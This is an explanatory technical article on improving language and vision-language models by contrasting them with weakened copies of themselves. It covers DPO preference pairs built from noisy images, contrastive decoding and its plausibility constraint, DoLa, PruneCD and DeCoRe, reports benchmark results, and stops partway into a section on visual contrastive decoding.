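# Training models against deliberately weakened copies of themselves

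## What does it mean to train a model against a weakened copy of itself?

Training a model against a weakened copy of itself can improve the model when there is no better model to learn from. The weakened copy makes predictions, and training pushes the original away from those predictions. The copy may be smaller, less trained or missing some layers, or it may be the same network given a degraded input. Researchers use this method with language models, vision-language models (which take a picture and text and answer in text) and image generators.

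Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried a simple version of this in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*. They gave LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, a picture and a question about it, such as a book cover and the question of who wrote the book. Then they added noise to the picture and asked the same model the same question. They discarded the pairs with identical answers, about half of their 16,000 cases, and used the rest to train the model to prefer its answer to the clean picture over its answer to the noisy one. Nobody checked whether any of the answers were correct. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter version improved from 30.5 to 37.2 on MM-Vet, a test of visual understanding graded by GPT-4.

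The *strong model* is the one to be improved, the *weak copy* is its worse counterpart, and the *handicap* is whatever makes the copy worse, in this case the noise. In contrastive decoding, which subtracts the weak copy's scores from the strong model's during generation, the two models are called the "expert" and the "amateur". The method treats the change from the weak copy's prediction to the strong model's as a direction of improvement. If moving from the noisy picture to the clean one made the answers better, then moving a little further in the same direction might make them better still. This extrapolates beyond the best answer observed, so it isn't guaranteed to hold.

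### Logits, checkpoints and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore about 7.4 (e²) times as likely. Subtracting one model's logits from another's is equivalent to dividing the second model's probabilities by the first's, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the same kind of subtraction works on complete answers as well as single tokens.

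A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. A *checkpoint* is a copy of those weights saved at some point during training. After a long first stage of training on general text, developers usually move on to *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given answers. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the next token of the given answer, so the loss falls as that probability rises.

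SFT gives a model examples to copy but none to avoid. A *preference pair* provides both, with two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Usually a person or a stronger model decides which is which, and this costs money. Zhu and colleagues put the price of 10,000 human-judged examples at about 3,000 dollars. Their own method instead marks the weakened copy's answer as rejected.

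### The DPO loss

The usual way to train on such pairs is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. For one pair the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log c(y_w) - \log c(y_l)]\big), \qquad c(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}
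$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- *x* is the prompt, which for LLaVA means the picture together with the question. The chosen answer is *y_w* (the winner) and the rejected one is *y_l* (the loser).
- π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training currently gives to an answer. π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability from the reference model, normally a frozen copy that the developers set aside before this stage began.
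- The fraction *c*(*y*) therefore measures how much more likely, or less likely, an answer has become since the start. The loss uses it twice, once for the chosen answer and once for the rejected one.
- β is a positive number that scales the result. Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss from the goal of earning a high reward while staying close to the reference model, and in that derivation β is the price of straying.
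- σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its output is the model's implied probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one.

At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, σ(0) is one half, and every pair has a loss of about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the value Zhu and colleagues used, the number inside σ becomes 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, and pushes harder on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

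The loss depends only on the gap between the two fractions, so it can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster.

The reference model and the weak copy are different models, though both are frozen and related to the model in training. The reference model isn't weakened, and serves only as the baseline from which the loss measures change. In the LLaVA experiment, the weak copy writes its answers before the DPO stage and takes no part in that stage. Training scores both the preferred and rejected answers against the *clean* picture, so the noise affects training only through the wording of the rejected answer.

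### What the handicap is, and where the contrast enters

Methods differ in how they weaken the copy. The simplest way is to use a smaller model. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a 13-billion-parameter model with a 125-million-parameter model from the same family. Other methods use a less-trained version of the same model. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model before and after fine-tuning, while *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses a model before and after post-training to write new training examples.

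A single network can also yield several weak copies. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026), the weak version of an audio model can be the model without the sound, the model with noisy sound, or a prediction taken from the network's early layers. The early-layer method is called DoLa and was first used on text models. For vision-language models, *CONCOR* (2026) describes visual contrastive decoding, which adds noise to the image, and instruction contrastive decoding, which puts a disturbing prefix before the instruction.

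Methods can apply the contrast at different stages. During generation, both versions score each next token and the method combines the scores, without changing any weights. In a training loss, the weak copy's scores or the spoiled input enter the quantity that training minimises. In data creation, the weak copy helps to produce texts, ordinary training follows, and the developers can then delete the copy. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) shows how similar the last two uses can be. Its method blurs, pixelates or edits the picture but keeps the answer, so the same answer counts as good beside the clear picture and bad beside the spoiled one. The spoiled picture enters the loss itself, whereas Zhu and colleagues used one only to obtain a rejected text.

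The table also includes *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

| Work or method | Handicap | Weights of the weak copy | Where the contrast is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | fewer parameters | its own | during generation |
| DoLa | early layers only | shared | during generation |
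| Visual contrastive decoding | noisy image | shared | during generation |
| Chen and colleagues | less training | its own, from the same training run | training loss |
| *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* | blurred, pixelated or edited image | shared | training loss |
| Geng and colleagues | fewer parameters | its own | training data |
| *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* | less training | its own, from an earlier stage | training data |
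| Zhu and colleagues | noisy image | shared with the starting model | training data |

Image generators have a counterpart, autoguidance, which steers generation away from the predictions of a smaller or less trained version of the generator.

### How much of "itself" is really the same model

The literature uses "itself" loosely. With a noisy image or an early-layer prediction, the strong and weak versions share one set of weights and differ only in the handicap. A checkpoint has the same architecture and a common history but different weights, which may keep changing, since Chen and colleagues update the weak model alongside the strong one. The 3-billion-parameter Llama, which Geng and colleagues call a "sibling", is a separate network of a different size with its own weights. *PORT* (2024) uses Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to write rejected reasoning steps for Falcon-11B, which comes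 from a different developer. Gemma-2B is not a copy of Falcon-11B, but the training step is much the same.

When the two models share weights, any systematic difference between their outputs comes from the handicap. The difference also reflects training data, style and anything else that separates the models if their weights are not shared. Even with shared weights, the difference is not purely one of quality.

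The weak copy is sometimes right, especially on easy questions. Geng and colleagues expect the smaller model's answer to be the better one occasionally, and rely on it being worse on average. *PORT* raises the same concern about Gemma, whose rejected steps are sometimes valid. The safeguard is to measure which answer is worse instead of assuming it. In *Model Agnostic Preference Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* (2025), a network outlines structures in medical images several times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The method then compares the outlines with a correct one to decide which to prefer. This requires the correct outline, however, and much of the attraction of using a weak copy was doing without correct answers.

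### Imitating a teacher, learning from weak labels

Two better-known techniques also train one model with the help of another. In *knowledge distillation*, a student model imitates a stronger teacher, often by matching the teacher's probabilities token by token. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one, with the aim of surpassing it. Both techniques use the other model's output as the training target. Chen and colleagues define their approach as improving the strong model through its systematic disagreement with the weak one, rather than through either kind of imitation.

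The same weak text can have opposite effects depending on how it is used in training. Geng and colleagues paired better and worse answers from models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning the Llama model to imitate the better answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO instead, to make it prefer those answers to the worse ones, raised the average to 64.5. That gain is slight, but the 8.4-point gap between the two results is large, and it comes from how the answers were used, since the better answers were the same in both cases.

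Some methods are borderline cases. *Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses clean-image and spoiled-image versions of one network, as Zhu and colleagues do, but trains the spoiled-image version to reproduce the clean-image predictions. This is distillation with the model as its own teacher, and the method marks none of the weak copy's answers as rejected. Training on 2,100 geometry problems, without being given the correct answers, raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 68.4 to 75.8 on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning over pictures.

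### What else is in the difference

The DPO loss has no term for whether an answer is true. Each training pair labels one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and the loss falls whenever the model learns to tell them apart, whatever feature it uses. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), a paper on microscope slides of tissue, points out that if one answer is more likely given the question alone, the loss can fall without the model reading the tissue.

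Geng and colleagues isolated the effect using a feature unrelated to correctness, the number of bold headings in an answer. Their 3-billion-parameter Llama model typically used about six. After they trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it averaged 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. The model followed the preference for more headings far beyond anything in the data.

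Responses written from a degraded input can mention the degradation itself. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) gave a later LLaVA model heavily noised pictures to collect plausible mistakes for the rejected side. When the model answered freely, it mostly replied that the picture was too blurry or noisy to judge. Training a model to reject such replies teaches it not to complain about blur, which it had little reason to do with a clear picture anyway. In *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a rejected description of a skier, written from a low-resolution photograph, mentions a "motion blur effect". The chosen descriptions in that experiment also came from a more careful prompt, so the pairs differ in the instructions as well as in the picture.

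Even the LLaVA result from the start has this ambiguity. The trained models scored higher, but they also wrote longer answers. Zhu and colleagues take the length as a sign of more detailed and meaningful responses. They may well be right, but we can't tell from the score alone. Correctness is only part of the difference between a strong model and its weakened copy. How large a part depends on the handicap and has to be measured for each one.

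## What happens when a weak model's predictions are subtracted from a strong one's?

Subtracting a weak model's predictions from a strong one's favours the tokens whose probability rises most from the weak model to the strong one. Without any training, this can make long texts less repetitive and raise scores on some reasoning tests. It can also select nonsense, or pass over an obvious correct answer for a rarer wrong one, so working versions limit where or how strongly the subtraction applies.

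### Why the most probable text is often poor

Li and colleagues designed contrastive decoding for open-ended writing, such as continuing a news article or a story. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, takes the most probable token at every step and tends to repeat itself in long passages. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities avoids the repetition, but one unlucky token can take the text off topic, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

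Greedy decoding loops because the model assigns repetitive text a high probability. On Wikipedia passages, Li and colleagues found an average log-probability per token of −0.79 for repetitive text and −3.20 for human text, so a search for the most probable text selects the repetitive one. This gap is wider in small models, so subtracting a small model's log-probability from a large one's reverses the order, giving 0.21 for the repetitive text and 0.62 for the human text.

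### The subtraction, one token at a time

At each position, the contrastive score of a token *x* is

$$
\text{score}(x) = \begin{cases} \log p_{\text{strong}}(x) - \log p_{\text{weak}}(x) & \text{if } p_{\text{strong}}(x) \ge \alpha \max_{w} p_{\text{strong}}(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The upper line is the subtraction, and the condition beside it is the *plausibility constraint*. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a token remains a candidate only if the strong model gives it at least a tenth of the probability of its top token.

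Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only four tokens can follow. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Strong model | Weak model | Strong ÷ weak | Score without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.64 | −0.44 |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 1.39 |
| the | 0.149 | 0.1999 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| zebra | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 2.30 |

Greedy decoding on the strong model would choose Sydney, which is wrong. The weak model makes the same mistake more strongly, so subtracting its predictions favours Canberra over Sydney. But "zebra" scores highest, because the score depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. A rise from 0.0001 in the weak model to 0.001 in the strong one counts as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5. The plausibility constraint removes "zebra" because its strong-model probability of 0.001 is below 0.045,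 a tenth of Sydney's, which leaves Canberra with the highest score.

Li and colleagues found that subtracting a weak model's predictions from a strong one's can favor an implausible token. In a context where the right continuation was "1961", their strong model gave "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion. The token still had the highest contrastive score because the weak model gave it a probability nearly 40,000 times lower.

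The constraint also matters when both models give the same token a high probability. After the fragment "unic", both give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is almost zero and many bad tokens would score higher without the constraint. With α at 0.1, no other token is probable enough to qualify, so "orn" is chosen. When Li and colleagues removed the constraint, the score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.92 to 0.01.

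### Better stories, but not better summaries

For the main tests, Li and colleagues generated 256-token continuations from the first 32 words of news, Wikipedia and story passages. They contrasted OPT-13B with OPT-125M, and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 small. They used beam search, which keeps several partial texts (here, five) instead of committing to one token at a time.

Crowd workers compared the contrastive text with text from nucleus sampling, a common method that draws at random from only the most probable tokens. They judged the contrastive text more coherent 2.6 times as often as the sampled text, and more fluent 1.4 times as often. For stories from GPT-2 XL, however, more raters found the sampled text more fluent.

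The weak model needs to make the same kinds of errors as the strong one, only worse. In the GPT-2 family, the best results came from pairing the largest model with the smallest. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, is even weaker, but using one gave a MAUVE score of only 0.73 because its errors are too crude to resemble the strong model's.

Summarisation scores were lower with a small summarisation model as the weak copy than with no subtraction. Li and colleagues argue that this happens because the most probable summaries under both models are already good, so there is no shared fault for the subtraction to remove.

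Even for open-ended text, a second model may be unnecessary. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which uses one model and penalises tokens whose internal representation is too close to that of an earlier token. Four graders judged texts from 150 prompts and preferred contrastive search in 65 to 68.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the type of text. MAUVE ranked contrastive decoding higher, which weakens the case for relying on that metric. Much of contrastive decoding's benefit in story writing seems to come from reducing repetition, which a direct penalty can also do.

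### A gentler subtraction for reasoning

The original score throws away the strong model's own ranking once a token has passed the constraint. A token with probability 0.05 can beat one with 0.45 if its ratio is better. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the constraint but changed the score to

$$
z_{\text{CD}} = (1+\beta)\, z_{\text{strong}} - \beta\, z_{\text{weak}}
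$$

where *z* stands for a token's logit and β sets the strength of the subtraction. In terms of probabilities, before rescaling, this is

$$
p_{\text{CD}}(x) \propto p_{\text{strong}}(x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(x)}{p_{\text{weak}}(x)}\right)^{\beta}
$$

With β at 0, the weak model has no influence. As β grows, the ratio dominates and the method approaches the original one. The two coefficients always add to 1, which keeps the overall scale of the logits roughly constant. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, defines contrastive decoding in general with the same formula, but writes α where O'Brien and Lewis write β.

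In the Australian example, setting β to 0.5 gives Canberra a probability of about 0.62, Sydney 0.28 and "the" 0.10. The strong model's slight preference for Sydney disappears once β passes 0.07. Even without the constraint, "zebra" would overtake Canberra only if β exceeded 6.5.

O'Brien and Lewis mostly contrasted LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model from Meta, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same design. Their results with β at 0.5 depended heavily on the task.

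| Task | Greedy or standard scoring | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions needing several facts) | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| MATH (harder competition problems) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
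| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.2 | 69.9 |
| Bare arithmetic expressions | 58.4 | 57.6 |

With β at 0.25, the GSM8K score reached 57.7, slightly above GPT-3.5's 57.1 at the time. With β at 1, it fell to 44.6, well below greedy decoding.

The method helps more with multi-step reasoning than with recall or calculation. It gave no consistent gain on GSM8K when the prompt left out worked reasoning steps. O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 GSM8K answers by hand and found that subtraction raised arithmetic errors from four to eight, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. That sample is too small to be conclusive. In a larger comparison of 26,000 sampled answers, those produced with subtraction copied less of the question. A small model could plausibly copy the question even more than a large one does.

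On MATH, the strong model may have had too little skill to amplify. O'Brien and Lewis conjecture that subtraction can't help with tasks far beyond the strong model's ability, because neither model has much of the relevant skill.

Contrasting LLaMA-65B with a fully trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave 49.9 on GSM8K, slightly worse than greedy decoding. Contrasting it with a checkpoint of the same 7-billion-parameter model, saved a tenth of the way through training, gave 57.0. Both weak models had the same number of parameters, so size alone can't explain the difference. The fully trained model had presumably learned some of the reasoning that the subtraction was supposed to strengthen, so subtracting its predictions removed useful skill along with the errors.

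### When the obvious answer loses

The plausibility constraint removes absurd tokens but can keep plausible wrong ones. Suppose the strong model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.10, while the weak model gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The strong-to-weak ratio is 0.92 for the right answer and 5 for the wrong one. The constraint keeps the wrong answer because 0.10 is just above the threshold of 0.09. The original method therefore chooses the wrong answer, although both models strongly favour the right one.

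Subtracting a weak model's predictions can rank an obvious answer below a rarer, worse one. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) call this "obvious blindness" in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*. In their example, the clues in a question about flying creatures point to bees. Both the tiny model and the large one give "bees" a high probability, but the large model also gives some probability to "invertebrates", a rare word to which the tiny model gives almost none. The subtraction then ranks "invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates can't fly.

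The gentler formula reduces the danger. In the numerical example, the right answer is still the most likely with β at 0.5, but its probability drops from 0.90 to 0.79. The wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one once β exceeds about 1.3. At 0.5, greedy decoding still gives the right answer because the top token stays the same, but sampling would give the wrong answer about twice as often as before.

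### The subtraction as a guess about a larger model

Chang and colleagues explain both the successes and the blindness by treating contrastive decoding as extrapolation. Plot a token's logit against the logarithm of model size, and assume that the points lie on a straight line. The weak and strong models supply two points, which fix the line. Rewriting the formula of O'Brien and Lewis as

$$
z_{\text{CD}} = z_{\text{strong}} + \beta\,(z_{\text{strong}} - z_{\text{weak}})
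$$

shows that it continues along this line past the strong model, by β times the distance between the two models. The result is the logit of a hypothetical larger model, whose size satisfies

$$
\log s_{\text{hypothetical}} = \log s_{\text{strong}} + \beta\,(\log s_{\text{strong}} - \log s_{\text{weak}})
$$

Chang and colleagues prove an equivalent statement, with a temperature *T* = 1 + 1/β in place of β.

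The 65-billion-parameter model is about 43 times the size of the 1.5-billion-parameter one. With β at 0.5, the subtraction corresponds to a hypothetical model √43 times the size of the strong one, or about 430 billion parameters. With β at 1, the hypothetical model has 2.8 trillion parameters. The original subtraction, with both models at their normal temperature, corresponds to an infinitely large model. Unsurprisingly, extrapolating this far from two models often goes wrong.

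This account helps explain several earlier findings. A wide gap between the models makes the trend easier to see, and a very small weak model is less likely to find the obvious answers. The models should also share their training data, since otherwise the trend reflects differences in data as well as size. If the weak model's training data makes it mention one politician more often than the strong model does, the subtraction pushes the text towards that politician's rival for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

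The account is also limited because its theorem requires *T* above 1, whereas Li and colleagues set the weak model's temperature to 0.5 or 1. Size also doesn't explain why an early checkpoint works better than a finished model with the same number of parameters. To explain that, the line would have to be drawn against the amount of training instead of size.

The straight line is the weakest assumption. A probability can't rise forever, and the probability of an obvious answer levels off early. Chang and colleagues' repair, asymptotic probability decoding, therefore uses models of intermediate sizes to fit a curve that levels off. For a token whose probability falls as models grow, the curve is

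$$
p(s) = p_{\infty} + a\, e^{-\max(0,\; b(s-d))}
$$

where *s* is the logarithm of model size, *a*, *b* and *d* set the shape, and *p*∞ is the probability at infinite size. For a token whose probability rises, the method fits the same curve to 1 − *p*. In the bees example, the curves for both words rise, but the one for "bees" levels off higher.

Running a whole family of models for every token would be slow, so Chang and colleagues trained the weak model on a million lines of Wikipedia until subtracting its logits from the strong model's gave probabilities close to *p*∞. They needed a small auxiliary network to supply the curves only during training, so generation takes the same amount of compute as ordinary contrastive decoding.

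The repair helped most on easier questions, where contrastive decoding's blindness to obvious answers should be worst. Chang and colleagues tested the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on QASC, a set of science questions, and measured perplexity, which is lower when the right answer is more probable. With only the question in the prompt, perplexity was 8.13 for the model alone, 7.74 with contrastive decoding and 7.77 with the repair. Adding the relevant facts made the questions easier, and ordinary subtraction helps little when even a tiny model can find the answer. Contrastive decoding then left perplexity almost unchanged, at 5.69 against 5.70 for the model alone, while the repair lowered it to 5.02.

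On CommonsenseQA, the repaired method raised accuracy from 65.8 to 68.5 per cent, above the 66.0 of a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. These figures are favourable to the method because Chang and colleagues chose the best temperature for each task and kept only questions where the right answer was among the strong model's top 20 tokens. In free writing with OPT, texts produced with the repaired method named fewer unsupported people and places, but the share of severely repetitive texts roughly doubled, from 2.5 to 5.2 per cent at one setting.

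### Predictions from an early layer

These methods require a suitable sibling model with the same vocabulary, and many models have none. Making the weak copy inside the strong network avoids this problem. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a final step turns the last layer's output into logits. *Early exit* applies that step to an earlier layer's output, which gives a prediction based on only part of the model's computation.

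*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) subtracts this early prediction from the final one. The paper's example is the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every depth because it is a plausible kind of answer, but the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the later layers, so the subtraction favours Olympia. At each token, DoLa compares the final prediction with those of several early layers and subtracts the one that differs most. It keeps the plausibility constraint, with α set to 0.1, and generation takes at most 8 per cent longer.

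Chuang and colleagues tested LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The share of answers graded both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 points across four model sizes. On GSM8K, the 65-billion-parameter model improved from 51.2 to 54.0, while the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 10.8 to 10.5.

On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the 33-billion-parameter model's combined score for truth and informativeness because the model answered more questions. The prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, and such a reply counts as true but uninformative. DoLa cut these replies from 38 to 8 per cent, while the share of true answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 per cent. The smaller models rarely refused to begin with, and their truth scores rose by about 10 to 12 points.

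Contrasting the same 33-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion-parameter version had the opposite effect, raising refusals to 63 per cent. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model is better at following instructions, including the instruction about having no comment. If so, the subtraction made the model follow the prompt more closely, and the truth score rose to 81.5 because the model declined to answer more often.

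### Removing layers from the middle

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *PruneCD* that early exit gives a poor weak copy, at least in newer models. They ran 1,000 trivia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how spread out each prediction was using *entropy*, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. They also counted how many of the full model's 25 most probable tokens appeared in the weak copy's top 25.

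| Prediction | Average entropy | Shared top-25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.37 | |
| Early exit, as in DoLa | 11.75 | 0.43 |
| Middle layers removed | 2.27 | 15.50 |

The maximum possible entropy for Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76 nats. The early prediction's entropy is close to this maximum, so the prediction is almost uniform. Subtracting it takes nearly the same amount from every token and leaves their order unchanged.

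DoLa's selection rule makes this worse. It selects the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, and a nearly uniform prediction differs a great deal. Yu and colleagues found that it consistently selected layer 16 when the candidates were layers 16 to 31, and that it selected layer 0 when they were layers 0 to 15.

This fits an earlier test in *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024), where DoLa hardly changed Llama 3's results. On questions with a supporting document, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 without DoLa and 69.7 or 69.5 with it, depending on the choice of layers. DoLa had larger effects on some of Yu and colleagues' benchmarks, but part of those effects may come from the penalty for repeating tokens that DoLa also includes.

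PruneCD instead skips a few layers in the middle of the network and runs the rest, including the last layers that sharpen the prediction. The method chooses the layers in advance:

1. It finds the half of the layers whose removal does least damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text.
2. It removes each of these layers in turn and measures the drop on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA.
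3. It builds the weak copy by leaving out the layers with the largest drops, between three and eight of them in the 8-billion-parameter model.

The weak copy should therefore still write fluently but get more facts wrong. Both versions run in one batch, generating 33.7 tokens per second, compared with 35.8 for greedy decoding.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were as follows.

| Benchmark | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
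|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

Most of the large gain on TruthfulQA comes from informativeness, which rose from 42 to 85 per cent, while truthfulness rose from 89 to 93 per cent. Yu and colleagues explain that the model often says "I have no comment" and then adds a short reason for its uncertainty. Graders count that as both true and informative. Such a reply may be better than a bare refusal, but it doesn't show that the model recalls more facts.

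TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which ask for factual answers, are a better guide to recall. PruneCD gained about 55 correct answers out of 11,313 on TriviaQA and about 23 out of 3,610 on Natural Questions. The 4-point gain on GSM8K is larger, and it held when Yu and colleagues kept the settings fixed across all tasks. PruneCD improves on DoLa in these tests, but the evidence for better reasoning is stronger than the evidence for better factual recall.

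### Dropout, quantization and masked attention

Other methods keep all the weak copy's layers but disrupt the computation inside them. In *Distillation Contrastive Decoding*, Phan, Tran and Phan (2024) tried dropout on the attention weights, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision. They also gave the weak copy worked examples with faulty reasoning, such as sums with the numbers in the wrong places, while the strong model saw correct examples.

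Their control without dropout makes it possible to separate the two handicaps.

| Model and task | Greedy | Faulty examples only | With quantization | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 14.3 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama2-13B, GSM8K | 29.4 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama2-7B, StrategyQA | 60.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Llama2-13B, StrategyQA | 65.2 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 71.1 |

The faulty examples produced more than half of the total gain in every row. Dropout added between 1.3 and 1.9 points, and quantization added almost nothing except in the last row. A quantized model makes nearly the same predictions as the original, so there may be too little difference to exploit. Phan and colleagues found that dropout rates between 0.2 and 0.4 usually worked best.

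In DeCoRe, Gema and colleagues target a more specific part of the model, its *retrieval heads*. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and retrieval heads are the ones that specialise in copying details from the prompt. DeCoRe finds them with a test that hides a fact in a long document, and switches off the most active ones to make the weak copy. It then sets the strength of the subtraction at each token to the entropy of the strong model's prediction, so it subtracts more when the model is unsure.

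NQ-Swap tests whether a model follows a document that contradicts well-known facts. Subtracting the predictions of a copy with some of its document-reading heads disabled raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's score from 60.6 to 66.1. Context-aware decoding, a simpler method that hides the document from the weak copy, reached 74.2. Hiding the document isolates the model's use of it more cleanly than disabling some of the heads that read it.

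Subtracting the predictions of a capable smaller model from the same family again made the stronger model worse. When Gema and colleagues subtracted the predictions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from those of the 70-billion-parameter version, the score on NQ-Swap fell from 76.1 to 68.4. On another test, the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction fell from 77.5 to 71.7 per cent. Small models have improved so much that the smallest in a family may now be too good to serve as the weak model.

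### Subtracting only where the model is unsure

Most tokens in a chain of reasoning are easy, and subtraction can only do harm or have no effect there. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies it only where the model's confidence is low compared with its recent tokens. The weak copy is the same network given a damaged version of its own reasoning, in which meaningless placeholders replace the tokens it was most confident about. In the earlier examples, this rule would probably leave the 0.90 answer alone and apply the subtraction where Sydney and Canberra had similar probabilities.

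With Qwen3-8B, a 2025 reasoning model, accuracy rose from 73.8 to 78.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, and from 69.6 to 72.5 on BRUMO and 44.6 to 47.9 on HMMT, two university-run contests. Tang and colleagues had tuned the thresholds on the 2025 AIME, so these three are fairer tests, but they are small. Each AIME year has 30 problems, so a gain of 5 points means solving 1.5 more problems, averaged over eight runs.

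In audio models, subtraction mainly corrects errors that come from uncertainty. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* reports that it reliably corrected guesses and false claims that there was no sound, but was much less successful with confident errors and flawed reasoning. The weak copy's output was full of hesitation, so subtracting its predictions mainly suppressed hesitation in the strong model's output.

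For text models, the plausibility constraint builds in a similar limit. If the strong model gave Sydney a probability of 0.95 and Canberra 0.04, Canberra would fall below the threshold of 0.095. The constraint would then remove the right answer before the subtraction, however low a probability the weak model gave it.

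## Does subtracting the answer to a spoiled image reduce hallucination?

Current evidence suggests that subtracting the answer to a spoiled image mostly does not reduce hallucination. Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, which is called object hallucination. Three widely used methods try to prevent this by subtracting the predictions the same model makes under a handicap. All three raised scores on a standard test, but two critical studies traced most of the gains to side effects, namely a general shift towards answering "Yes" and a plausibility constraint that makes random sampling less random.

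### Three ways to handicap the same network

All three methods subtract logits much as O'Brien and Lewis do, usually at a strength of 1, but they compute both sets of logits with the same weights.

*Visual contrastive decoding* (VCD) spoils an image by adding random noise in hundreds of small steps until little of the image is left. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* that a model that can't see clearly falls back on habits from its training data. In their example of a picture of a black banana, "black" becomes less probable as the noise increases, and the model favours "yellow" or "green". Subtracting the noisy prediction should therefore make "black" more probable.

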